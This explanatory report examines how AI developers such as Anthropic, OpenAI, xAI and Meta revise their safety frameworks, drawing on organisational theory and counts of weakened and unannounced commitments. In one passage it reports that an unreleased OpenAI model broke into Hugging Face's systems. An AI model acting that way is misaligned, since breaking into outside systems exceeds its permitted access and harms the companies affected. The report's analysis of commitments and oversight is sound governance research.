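# When and why AI developers abruptly rewrite their safety commitments

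## What do AI developers promise about safety, and what counts as a rewrite?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety policies in which they promise to test models for hazardous abilities, protect them from theft, and in certain cases stop developing a model until they can make it safe. Few laws address these issues, so outsiders often have little besides these promises to tell them how a company will behave. But the company itself usually decides when to change its promises. The changes range from correcting a footnote to replacing nearly a whole policy at once.

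A commitment is a statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, and some are worded more strictly than others. Meta writes that it "will stop development" of a model if it cannot reduce the model's critical risks, while xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Both passages appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

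AI developers make safety commitments through safety frameworks, governance structures and deployment norms. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and handle severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

A company's governance structure determines who can enforce or change its safety framework. This structure includes the board, the charter and the company's legal form, such as whether a nonprofit controls it. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees executives' safety decisions. A change in governance can affect how reliable the framework is without changing its text, because a promise to hold back a model depends on someone having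 the authority and the will to do it.

Deployment norms cover what a developer releases, to whom and for what uses. OpenAI released its Astra model broadly in September 2026 but kept the most powerful hacking tools for a limited group, a plan Axios described in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some of these norms are written in a policy. Others are habits that outsiders can only infer from past launches, and a developer can drop them without editing a policy.

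### Where safety frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December. It later noted in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that this was well before any model came near the abilities its framework covers. Google DeepMind's first version dates from 17 May 2024, according to the version list on the company's page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Later that month, sixteen companies agreed at an international AI summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

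Most of these policies began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own a "voluntary framework". The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, while a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to explain how it meets such requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go further than the law requires. Developers remain freest to change those extra practices.

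### How a safety framework works

In a framework, the developer picks abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises stronger protection once a model has them. The most common of these abilities are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. METR breaks the frameworks down into nine parts and counts how many of the twelve developers include each.

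| Part of the framework | What the developer sets out | Developers (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of ability at which a model needs new protection | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will stop thieves from copying the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | How it will stop users from misusing the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
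| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | How its tests will bring out the model's full ability | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How and when it will change the policy | 12 |

All twelve developers provide for changing their framework, so the possibility of revision is part of the original promise. Only eight provide for halting development. Allowing revisions can be reasonable, because methods for testing models are new and a company that never updated its first framework would soon be running outdated tests.

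Developers have different rules for changing their safety frameworks. At Anthropic, under the version that METR quotes, the chief executive and a designated officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also promises to publish the new text before it takes effect, with a log of the differences. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's ordinary decision process. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, needs board approval and advice from outside experts to raise its thresholds. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates, and the company publishes them "where appropriate". No outsider can veto a change under any of these rules, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

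Some developers also include a competitor clause, a provision that makes their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The conditions include announcing the adjustment and staying more protective than the rival. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

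### One if-then commitment, from test to consequence

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific step if a model reaches a given level of capability. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release if safeguards fall behind what the model can do. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company has taken measures to keep the risk acceptable.

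OpenAI's rule on cybersecurity is both at once, and the company had to apply it in August 2026. The rule, as set out in the 2025 framework, has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction alone. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

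Several steps lie between a test score and either consequence. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can order deeper study, such as having human experts try to draw out the dangerous ability. It then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, using all the evidence and not only the scores. A further report covers the safeguards. The group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. Each step leaves room for discretion, even though the final rule looks mechanical.

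On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. It tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released Astra two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

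OpenAI stopped a good deal of work, which it said greatly set back its research, but it continued work on Astra that met the new controls. It is hard to judge whether this kept OpenAI's promise, because the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached that level, but had not done so by 18 August, so it was setting the standard and judging its own compliance in the same few weeks. In its defence, on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the promised halt was to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also gave two reasons for slowing down: the evidence about Astra, and a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the pause the if-then commitment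 would have produced alone.

### Revisions, rewrites and their direction

A revision is any new version of a published commitment or structure. A rewrite is a revision that changes most of a document's commitments at once, or changes who has power over them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, was a small revision that amended one footnote. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a rewrite, which Anthropic calls "comprehensive". Changing a single line can also be a rewrite if it changes who has power over the commitments, for instance by moving the power to approve changes from the board to the chief executive.

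Even a small edit can be a material change, meaning one that alters a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. For example, the footnote in version 2.2 defined which thieves Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models had to withstand. The earlier text excluded highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state, while the new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general. This change is a weakening, because the commitment binds the developer less than before.

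Revisions can strengthen commitments too. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, weakened one commitment and strengthened another. Anthropic no longer had to share its full, unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees. But it now had to mark in the public reports where it had removed material. Classifying such a revision as simply "weaker" or "stronger" loses information, so it makes more sense to classify each material change separately.

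Some changes also move a commitment from one document to another. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities it tracks and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior and its bans on political uses. This narrowed the framework, and it may also have weakened OpenAI's protection against manipulation, depending on how the company applies those other rules.

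### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

A developer's written commitments and its practice can also change separately. By 18 August 2026 OpenAI had tightened its practice by requiring stricter isolation and monitoring during training, but it had not yet changed its framework. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new version of the framework was in progress. Practice can also loosen while the text stays the same, either suddenly or through drift, a series of steps so small that none looks like a break.

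A developer breaks a safety promise if it falls short of the commitment as written, but rewriting the commitment may make the same conduct permissible. Evidence of broken promises is easy to mistake for evidence of rewrites. The most systematic study of whether companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the eight voluntary commitments on AI that the White House obtained from leading companies, starting in July 2023. The team divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The team settled the remaining cases by discussion.

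The average score was 52%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, and the 52% average doesn't show that companies broke half their promises. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, and some of the signatories largely do not develop models. Scores can also make companies look better than they are. Most got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

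Developers sometimes miss a commitment and then revise it. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline in its first policy. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal and argued that the delay had produced better tests. The new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval to six months, so the same tests on the same dates would have complied with it.

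## What does research on organisations say about sudden change?

Anthropic made a small adjustment after a small miss when it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Many management researchers think that companies rarely transform themselves through a long series of such adjustments. According to their theory, punctuated equilibrium, organisations pass through long stable periods broken by short periods of fundamental change. They borrowed the name from biology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for long stretches and change in short bursts.

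Most of the evidence comes from computer makers, banks and hospitals between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. None of these organisations published promises about dangerous technology, so the findings apply to AI developers only by analogy.

### Convergent periods and reorientations

Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli set out the theory for companies in *Organizational Evolution* (1985). In their account, a company spends most of its life in convergent periods, when it makes small changes that fit its existing strategy. It hires people who suit it, writes procedures for them, and builds relationships with customers who want what it already makes. These changes help the company run smoothly but make it harder to change direction, because more people and routines come to depend on the current arrangement.

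Meanwhile, the company may be growing less suited to its environment. Tushman and Romanelli describe two pressures that can end a convergent period: a long spell of poor performance, and a major change in competition, technology or law. If the top executives respond, the company goes through a reorientation, in which its strategy, distribution of power, structure and controls all change at nearly the same time. In the deepest upheavals, which they call recreations, the company's core beliefs change too. But executives may also fail to respond, and the company may then decline.

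The theory divides a company's strategic orientation, meaning what it does and how it is organised, into five parts. Each has a rough counterpart in an AI developer.

| Facet | What it covers | Counterpart in an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Core beliefs and values | What the company thinks it is for | The mission in its charter, and its view of how far safety should limit releases |
| Strategy | Products, markets, technology and timing | Which models it builds, when it releases them and to whom |
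| Distribution of power | Who can decide, and who can overrule them | The board, the chief executive, and bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Structure | How the company divides and groups its work | Where safety teams sit and whom they report to |
| Control systems | How the company checks and steers its own conduct | The safety framework, with its thresholds, tests and reviews |

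A safety framework belongs mainly to a developer's control systems, so a developer could replace its whole framework while keeping the same strategy, leaders and structure. Tushman and Romanelli would not call that rewrite a reorientation. It might even be an ordinary adjustment within a convergent period, if it brings the written rules into line with what the company already does.

Connie Gersick explained in *Revolutionary Change Theories* (1991) why the facets tend to change together. She compared Tushman and Romanelli's theory with similar theories of adult lives, work groups, scientific fields, species and physical systems. In each she found a "deep structure", the basic choices about what parts a system has and what activities keep it going. In an organisation these choices depend on one another, so changing only one causes trouble with the others, and people tend to undo the change.

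Gersick compared deep structure to the playing field and rules of a game. Players constantly change tactics during a match while still playing the same game, but a revolution changes the rules. A company that revises its policy every few months may therefore still be in equilibrium if the revisions don't change its basic choices.

People also protect the deep structure. They may see no alternative, fear losing what they have, or have obligations to others who rely on the current arrangement. Gersick argued that the old structure has to be dismantled before a new one can form, so during a revolution even the people in charge cannot be sure how it will end.

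Revolutions can also start without a crisis. In earlier research, Gersick followed eight project groups and found that each dropped its first approach and took up a new one about halfway to its deadline, whether it had days or months. Newcomers can start a revolution too, because they are less attached to the old arrangement. For an AI developer, a scheduled policy review or a planned launch might prompt sudden change, as the midpoint did for the project groups. An outsider who looked only for scandals and emergencies would then miss the cause.

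### Tests on computer makers and banks

Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested the theory on 25 US companies that began making minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the time, between 1967 and 1969. They used public documents to trace substantial changes in each company's strategy, structure and distribution of power. They counted a company as transformed only if all three changed, and called the transformation revolutionary if this happened within two years and non-revolutionary if it took longer.

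A large majority of the transformations were revolutionary. Small changes in the separate facets did not add up to a transformation, which is the strongest evidence here against gradual change. Major changes in the environment and the arrival of a new chief executive both made a transformation more likely.

These results fit the theory well, but they came from the two people who had proposed it, and they covered only a small group of young companies in a turbulent industry. The effect of a new chief executive is also hard to interpret. New leaders often replace other senior managers, which changes the distribution of power. That was one of the three changes that made up a transformation, so the definition may have produced part of the effect. Romanelli and Tushman also did not measure control systems, the facet that includes safety frameworks.

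Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005) say in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* that, more than a decade later, this was still the only large study over time to have tested the theory's central claim. They repeated the test on 50 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1975 to 1995, choosing banking because it was less turbulent than the minicomputer business. This time revolutionary transformations were common, but so were non-revolutionary ones, in which banks changed their strategy, structure and distribution of power one at a time.

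The banking study supported the theory better on what triggers a revolution. Banks were more likely to undergo a revolutionary transformation after a major shift in regulation, or after appointing a top executive with no previous ties to the company. Contrary to what Tushman and Romanelli had proposed in 1985, banks whose performance had fallen severely were less likely to transform, perhaps because a bank in serious trouble lacks the money and attention for it. Revolutionary transformation also made no significant difference to how well the banks performed afterwards, so there was no sign that changing in one burst was the better method.

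*Transformation of Strategic Types* (1999), by contrast, reports that banks with weaker financial results were more likely to switch from one type of strategy to another. Changes in the dominant coalition, the group of managers who in practice set a company's direction, also predicted a later switch. Such findings may differ partly because researchers measure strategic change in different ways, an explanation that *Managerial change and strategic change* offers for conflicting results about managers and strategy. Wischnevsky and Damanpour required several facets to change, whereas a switch of strategic type involves only one.

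All three studies link changes in senior leadership to later transformation, but their results on performance conflict. A change of leadership therefore looks like a more promising warning sign for AI developers than financial trouble, although all three studies could reflect the same overlap between new leaders and shifts in power.

### How hospitals and thrifts responded to new rules

When a law changes for a whole industry on a known date, it is easier to see what follows. *Organizational Environments in Flux* (Haveman, Russo and Meyer, 2001) examines two such changes in California in 1982. It covers 119 nonprofit hospitals from 1978 to 1991 and 216 thrifts from 1977 to 1986. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, traditionally took in savings and made home loans.

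The new rules threatened the hospitals. California made them compete on price and ended a review process that had kept out new competitors, while the federal government began paying them a fixed rate for each diagnosis instead of covering their costs. The thrifts, by contrast, gained an opportunity because a federal law let them make a much wider range of investments, such as consumer and commercial loans, though it also exposed them to more competition from banks.

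Haveman and colleagues separated the immediate effect of the rules from the effect that built up with each further year, and controlled for factors such as an organisation's size, its age and the state of the economy. The hospitals had offered an average of about 82 of the 135 services on the researchers' list, and the estimated immediate effect was a loss of about four. They then expanded again, and took roughly five years to exceed their old range. The thrifts quickly moved an extra 2.7% of their assets into new lines of business, but their expansion into new markets then slowed and was back to its old pace in just under three years.

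Leadership changed more slowly. Neither hospitals nor thrifts replaced their chief executives at a significantly higher rate immediately after the new rules, but the rate then rose each year by 10% among hospitals and 24% among thrifts. The increase among thrifts came from promoting insiders, with no significant rise in appointments from outside. In the banking study, outsiders made revolutionary change more likely. New rules may therefore increase turnover among chief executives for years without bringing in the kind of leader most likely to make such a change.

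Hospitals that replaced their chief executive soon after the new rules improved their return on sales by an estimated 1.6 points, against an average of 3.9, and the benefit shrank by about 0.3 points for each year a hospital waited. Haveman and colleagues had expected boards to be slow even where a quick change would help, because people who hold power can use it to keep their positions.

The study shows that a sudden change in the law can produce both quick and slow responses in the same organisation. It gives less support to the idea that everything changes at once, since a hospital might cut services in the first year and replace its chief executive in the sixth. Because the rules applied to every organisation in each industry at about the same time, the study has no comparison group, and other developments of the mid-1980s, such as cheaper computing, may explain part of the result.

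The new rules were also expected, since legislators usually debate large changes in public for a long time. But Haveman and colleagues argue that companies still tend to misjudge the consequences. Their example is the breakup of the US telephone company AT&T. In 1983, two prominent participants in the proceedings wrote that AT&T had clearly won, because it had kept the best businesses and lost the restrictions on them. About 18 months later, the same two explained why the local companies split off from AT&T would do better. State regulators had unexpectedly blocked increases in local rates and forced AT&T to pass on some of its long-distance revenue. So an outsider who knows when a new AI law will take effect may still find it hard to tell whether developers will strengthen or weaken their commitments.

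When a whole industry is in upheaval, it is also hard to tell which changes a company would have made anyway. Meyer, Brooks and Goes (1990), in *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions*, ran into this problem in a study of 30 hospitals around San Francisco. They had expected the hospitals' environment to change and planned to compare how each hospital responded and then performed, but the change was more intense than they had foreseen. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two hospitals merged, three were acquired, and there were seven changes of chief executive. The researchers concluded that their theory could not account for this, so they built a new one that classifies change by whether it is continuous or discontinuous and whether it happens in one firm or across an industry.

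| | Continuous change | Discontinuous change |
|---|---|---|
| In one firm | Adaptation | Metamorphosis |
| Across an industry | Evolution | Revolution |

Tushman and Romanelli's theory is about metamorphosis, or sudden change within a single organisation. If one AI developer rewrites its framework while its rivals leave theirs alone, the cause is probably internal. If several do so within a few months, it makes more sense to look for a shared cause, such as a new law or a jump in what models can do. Meyer and colleagues add that the types of change can overlap, so a shared shock may trigger a change that was already overdue at one company.

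### Change without upheaval

Some researchers think punctuated equilibrium doesn't describe how the fastest-moving companies work. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, studied how six firms in the computer industry developed new products. They accept that the theory dominates academic work, but argue that many firms compete by changing continuously. Hewlett-Packard, for instance, went from making instruments to making computers through a steady flow of new products.

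The successful firms in their study had a few strict rules about priorities and responsibilities, and otherwise let people improvise. They ran many cheap experiments to learn about the future. They also moved from one project to the next at a regular pace rather than waiting for events to force them.

AI developers look a lot like these firms: they release models every few months, test new safeguards as they go, and publish policies that provide for their own revision. If they also change their commitments in this way, the important changes will be spread over many versions, and an outsider who watches only for a dramatic rewrite will miss them. But Brown and Eisenhardt studied product development at six firms and did not count transformations, so their work shows that continuous change is possible, but not how common it is. A company can also change its products constantly while the same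 people hold power.

According to the review *How Organizational Transformation Has Been Continuously Changing and Not Changing* (2017), strategy research as a whole had moved from studying transformation towards studying continuous change. Some researchers combine the two. *Shapes of organizational change*, a case study of the Dutch brewer Heineken, describes how radical and incremental changes affected each other when the company overhauled its beer distribution. It also covers a period of inertia caused by a chief executive's long tenure, and the problems with the succession.

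The disagreement may partly come from how closely observers look. In a review of research on organisational change, Weick and Quinn (1999) distinguish episodic change, which is infrequent and usually deliberate, from continuous change, in which people keep making small adjustments that can add up to something large. They argue that an organisation seems from a distance to repeat the same routines until a revolution interrupts them, while an observer close up sees people adapting all the time.

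Published policies alone cannot show whether an AI developer changed suddenly, because outsiders rarely see what staff did in the months before publication. An abrupt new version may record changes that had already happened gradually, including through drift. A company may also change course overnight and then introduce the new wording in stages.

### Simulations of the theory

Other researchers have turned the theory into computer models, which forces them to specify steps that a verbal account can leave vague. Anjali Sastry built one from Tushman and Romanelli's text in *Problems and Paradoxes in a Model of Punctuated Organizational Change* (1997). In her model, a company that no longer fits its environment performs badly, and poor performance increases the pressure to change. The company reorients once the pressure is great enough to overcome its inertia.

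Right after the reorientation, the company has given up its old routines but is not yet good at the new ones, so its performance stays low or falls further. Low performance creates new pressure to change, and the company now has little inertia to resist it, so it reorients again before the new strategy has had time to work. It can repeat this until it fails, even if one of the strategies it abandoned would have suited it well.

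Sastry found that successful reorientation required two additions to the original theory. The company needed a routine for checking whether its strategy fitted its environment, instead of relying on performance alone. It also needed to suspend judgement for a trial period after each reorientation. A rewritten safety framework could need a trial period too, because its first months will probably bring confusion and missed deadlines whether or not the new rules are any good. A developer that took these as proof of failure might rewrite the framework again too early. But a bad safety rule could do serious harm before the trial period ends, a danger that Sastry's companies did not face.

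Modelers disagree about how to turn the theory into a simulation. In *Dynamics of Organizational Change*, Pala and Vennix point out shortcomings in Sastry's model and an earlier one, and propose a version they consider closer to what Tushman and Romanelli meant. Sastry's result therefore depends on her reading of the theory, and it comes from simulated companies.

*An Organizational Learning Model of Convergence and Reorientation* describes another simulation, in which a population of organisations learn from their own experience, and argues that such learning can account for long stability broken by sudden change. If so, finding that AI developers change their commitments in bursts would rule out steady change, but it would not prove that a deep structure had been holding the commitments in place.

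### Predictions for safety commitments

The theory would be of little use if any history of revisions could confirm it. A supporter could call every quiet period an equilibrium and every busy one a revolution, and could nearly always find some event shortly before a rewrite to call the trigger. Before looking at the cases, researchers therefore need to decide what counts as a rewrite and how soon before it a trigger must occur.

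The first framework dates from September 2023, so the history of these documents is not much longer than the two years that Romanelli and Tushman allowed for a single revolution. A six-month window would be stricter for AI developers. The theory does not predict whether a rewrite will strengthen or weaken commitments, so the tests below have to count both.

1. A few rewrites should contain most of a developer's material changes, and the revisions in between should change little. This is false if the material changes are spread fairly evenly over time. Some bunching is inevitable because companies publish their policies in versions, so the dates on which practice changed should show the same pattern wherever outsiders can find them.

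2. Small revisions should not add up to a fundamental change. This is false if a series of minor edits leaves a developer's commitments as different from the originals as a rewrite would have done.

3. A rewrite of a safety framework should come within six months, before or after, of a substantial change in the developer's strategy, structure or distribution of power. This is false if most rewrites happen alone. It is also false if such changes are just as common in periods without a rewrite, which is a real possibility in an industry where companies reorganise often.

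4. Rewrites should be more frequent in the year after a new chief executive arrives, especially one from outside, or after a major shift in law, technology or competition. This is false if developers rewrite their commitments just as often at other times. The hospitals and thrifts took years to replace their leaders, so a slow response could escape this test, but allowing several years would make the prediction almost impossible to refute.

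5. A long calm should follow each rewrite, as the developer settles into a new convergent period. This is false if material changes continue at the same rate afterwards. A second rewrite within a few months would also count against Tushman and Romanelli's original account, though it would fit Sastry's model of a company that judges its new arrangements too soon.

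## Do safety policies change in bursts?

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a revision changed, because the developers choose them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a better measure. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs and announcements explaining the revisions. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver had each published at least two versions, and the other five had published only one.

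Zhu mainly wanted to know whether developers tell readers what they have changed. But the same counts measure the size of each revision, so they can be used to look for bursts.

### How Zhu counted changes

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive policy versions. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage that serves the same purpose in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. "Relocated" means that the commitment now appears only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as added. Zhu treats a commitment reworded at the same strength as retained, because the change is not material.

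Some changes strengthen a policy in one way and weaken it in another, and Zhu counts these as weakened. For example, Meta's old policy was not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but its 2026 revision allows Meta to deploy such a model after validating safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own explanation of the revision. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the explanation mentions the commitment, or its general type, but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the explanation does not identify, and it has two forms:

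strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0, for example, involved 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 were partially announced and 27 were silent. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is therefore 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent ones, is 31% (27 of 86).

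### What developers changed and what they announced

Across the eight revisions that came with explanations, the explanations left out 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so this rate can't be calculated for it.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu's figure is still 70% without the mixed changes. Both figures exclude the 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them by Meta, so they don't show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Most of the affected commitments also survived in some form. In the eight explained revisions, developers weakened 148 commitments but kept them in the framework, removed 31 and relocated eight.

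On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening as a weakening, but they tended to describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to conceal anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in new features.

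Some of the unannounced changes were important. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic wrote instead that it "will act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation. A narrower promise to pause training remained until version 3.0, when Anthropic dropped it and explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what rivals did. The pause commitment weakened in two steps, sixteen months apart, although the announcements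 alone suggest that it stayed intact for more than two years and then ended all at once.

The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. Changelogs often describe a whole section in one line, so splitting the section into more commitments makes it look less well explained. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%.

Language models also did much of the coding. Claude helped with the first pass over all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually, then re-examined 249 entries on which repeat runs had disagreed with the existing codes. These corrections cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. No other person coded the texts independently, and every model used was a version of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

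As a further check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they matched Zhu at 0.92 or higher on whether and how a commitment had changed, but at only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change. The counts of changed commitments are therefore more reliable than the rates of unannounced changes, and only the counts bear on the size of a revision.

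### The size of each revision

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework to version 3.0. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them and strengthened four, so it altered 60 of the 69, or 87%. Zhu published the counts but did not calculate what share of a framework each revision altered.

The table shows the same figure for all twelve pairs and for a thirteenth, Anthropic's version 3.1, which Zhu traced separately. Zhu covered 61 commitments in that comparison and found five material changes. One was an addition, so Anthropic altered four of the 60 existing commitments. "Weakened" in the table includes removed and relocated commitments.

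| Revision | Dates | Gap | Commitments in older version | Weakened | Strengthened | Share altered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Sep 2023 – Oct 2024 | 13 months | 73 | 47 | 10 | 78% | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | May 2025 – Feb 2026 | 9 months | 69 | 56 | 4 | 87% | 26 |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.1 | Feb 2026 – Apr 2026 | 5 weeks | 60 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 1 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Dec 2023 – Apr 2025 | 16 months | 41 | 30 | 2 | 78% | 10 |
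| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 8 months | 33 | 17 | 7 | 73% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Sep 2025 – Apr 2026 | 7 months | 39 | 6 | 10 | 41% | 11 |
| xAI first to second draft | Feb 2025 | 10 days | 42 | 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| xAI draft to first full version | Feb 2025 – Aug 2025 | 6 months | 42 | 17 | 10 | 64% | 7 |
| xAI August to December version | Aug 2025 – Dec 2025 | 4 months | 43 | 1 | 3 | 9% | 5 |
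| xAI December to June version | Dec 2025 – Jun 2026 | 6 months | 48 | 24 | 10 | 71% | 10 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Feb 2025 – Apr 2026 | 14 months | 49 | 11 | 13 | 49% | 57 |
| Microsoft first to second version | Feb 2025 – Feb 2026 | 12 months | 40 | 9 | 4 | 33% | 8 |
| Naver first version to 2.0 | Jun 2024 – Jul 2026 | 25 months | 17 | 11 | 4 | 88% | 9 |

Seven of the thirteen revisions changed more than half of the existing commitments, so they count as rewrites. Three changed less than a tenth, and the other three fell in between.

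The measure gives the same weight to a commitment that lost one item from a list as to one that the developer deleted. It also ignores additions, which matters most for Meta. Meta's revision falls just short of a rewrite at 49%, although it added more commitments than the old framework contained. If additions count as changes, Meta's figure rises to 76% and the figure for Google DeepMind's version 3.1 rises to 54%, making nine rewrites out of thirteen.

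Naver's 88% is the least reliable figure, because the company's 2024 framework exists in English only as a summary page, from which Zhu could extract just 17 commitments. One was a goal of evaluating AI systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In the 2026 version, Naver instead assesses a system's impact before launch and evaluates it afterwards. That change is clear, but Zhu might have found more unchanged commitments by comparing the full original.

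### Large and small revisions at xAI

xAI's history is the best evidence for bursts. xAI (2025) published a first draft on 10 February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months. A second draft followed ten days later, with one material change and the same promise. The first full version came out on 20 August, about three months late.

The full August version loosened several firm commitments from the second draft. In the draft, xAI (2025) said that internal and outside experts would attack its safeguards, and that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm. In the August version, xAI (2025) said that it "may notify" the authorities if it decides this is warranted, and it no longer promised outside testing of safeguards.

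*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identified the same changes by a different method. A team at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the team could compare versions. xAI's new framework scored lower than its old one on outside checks, incident escalation and information sharing.

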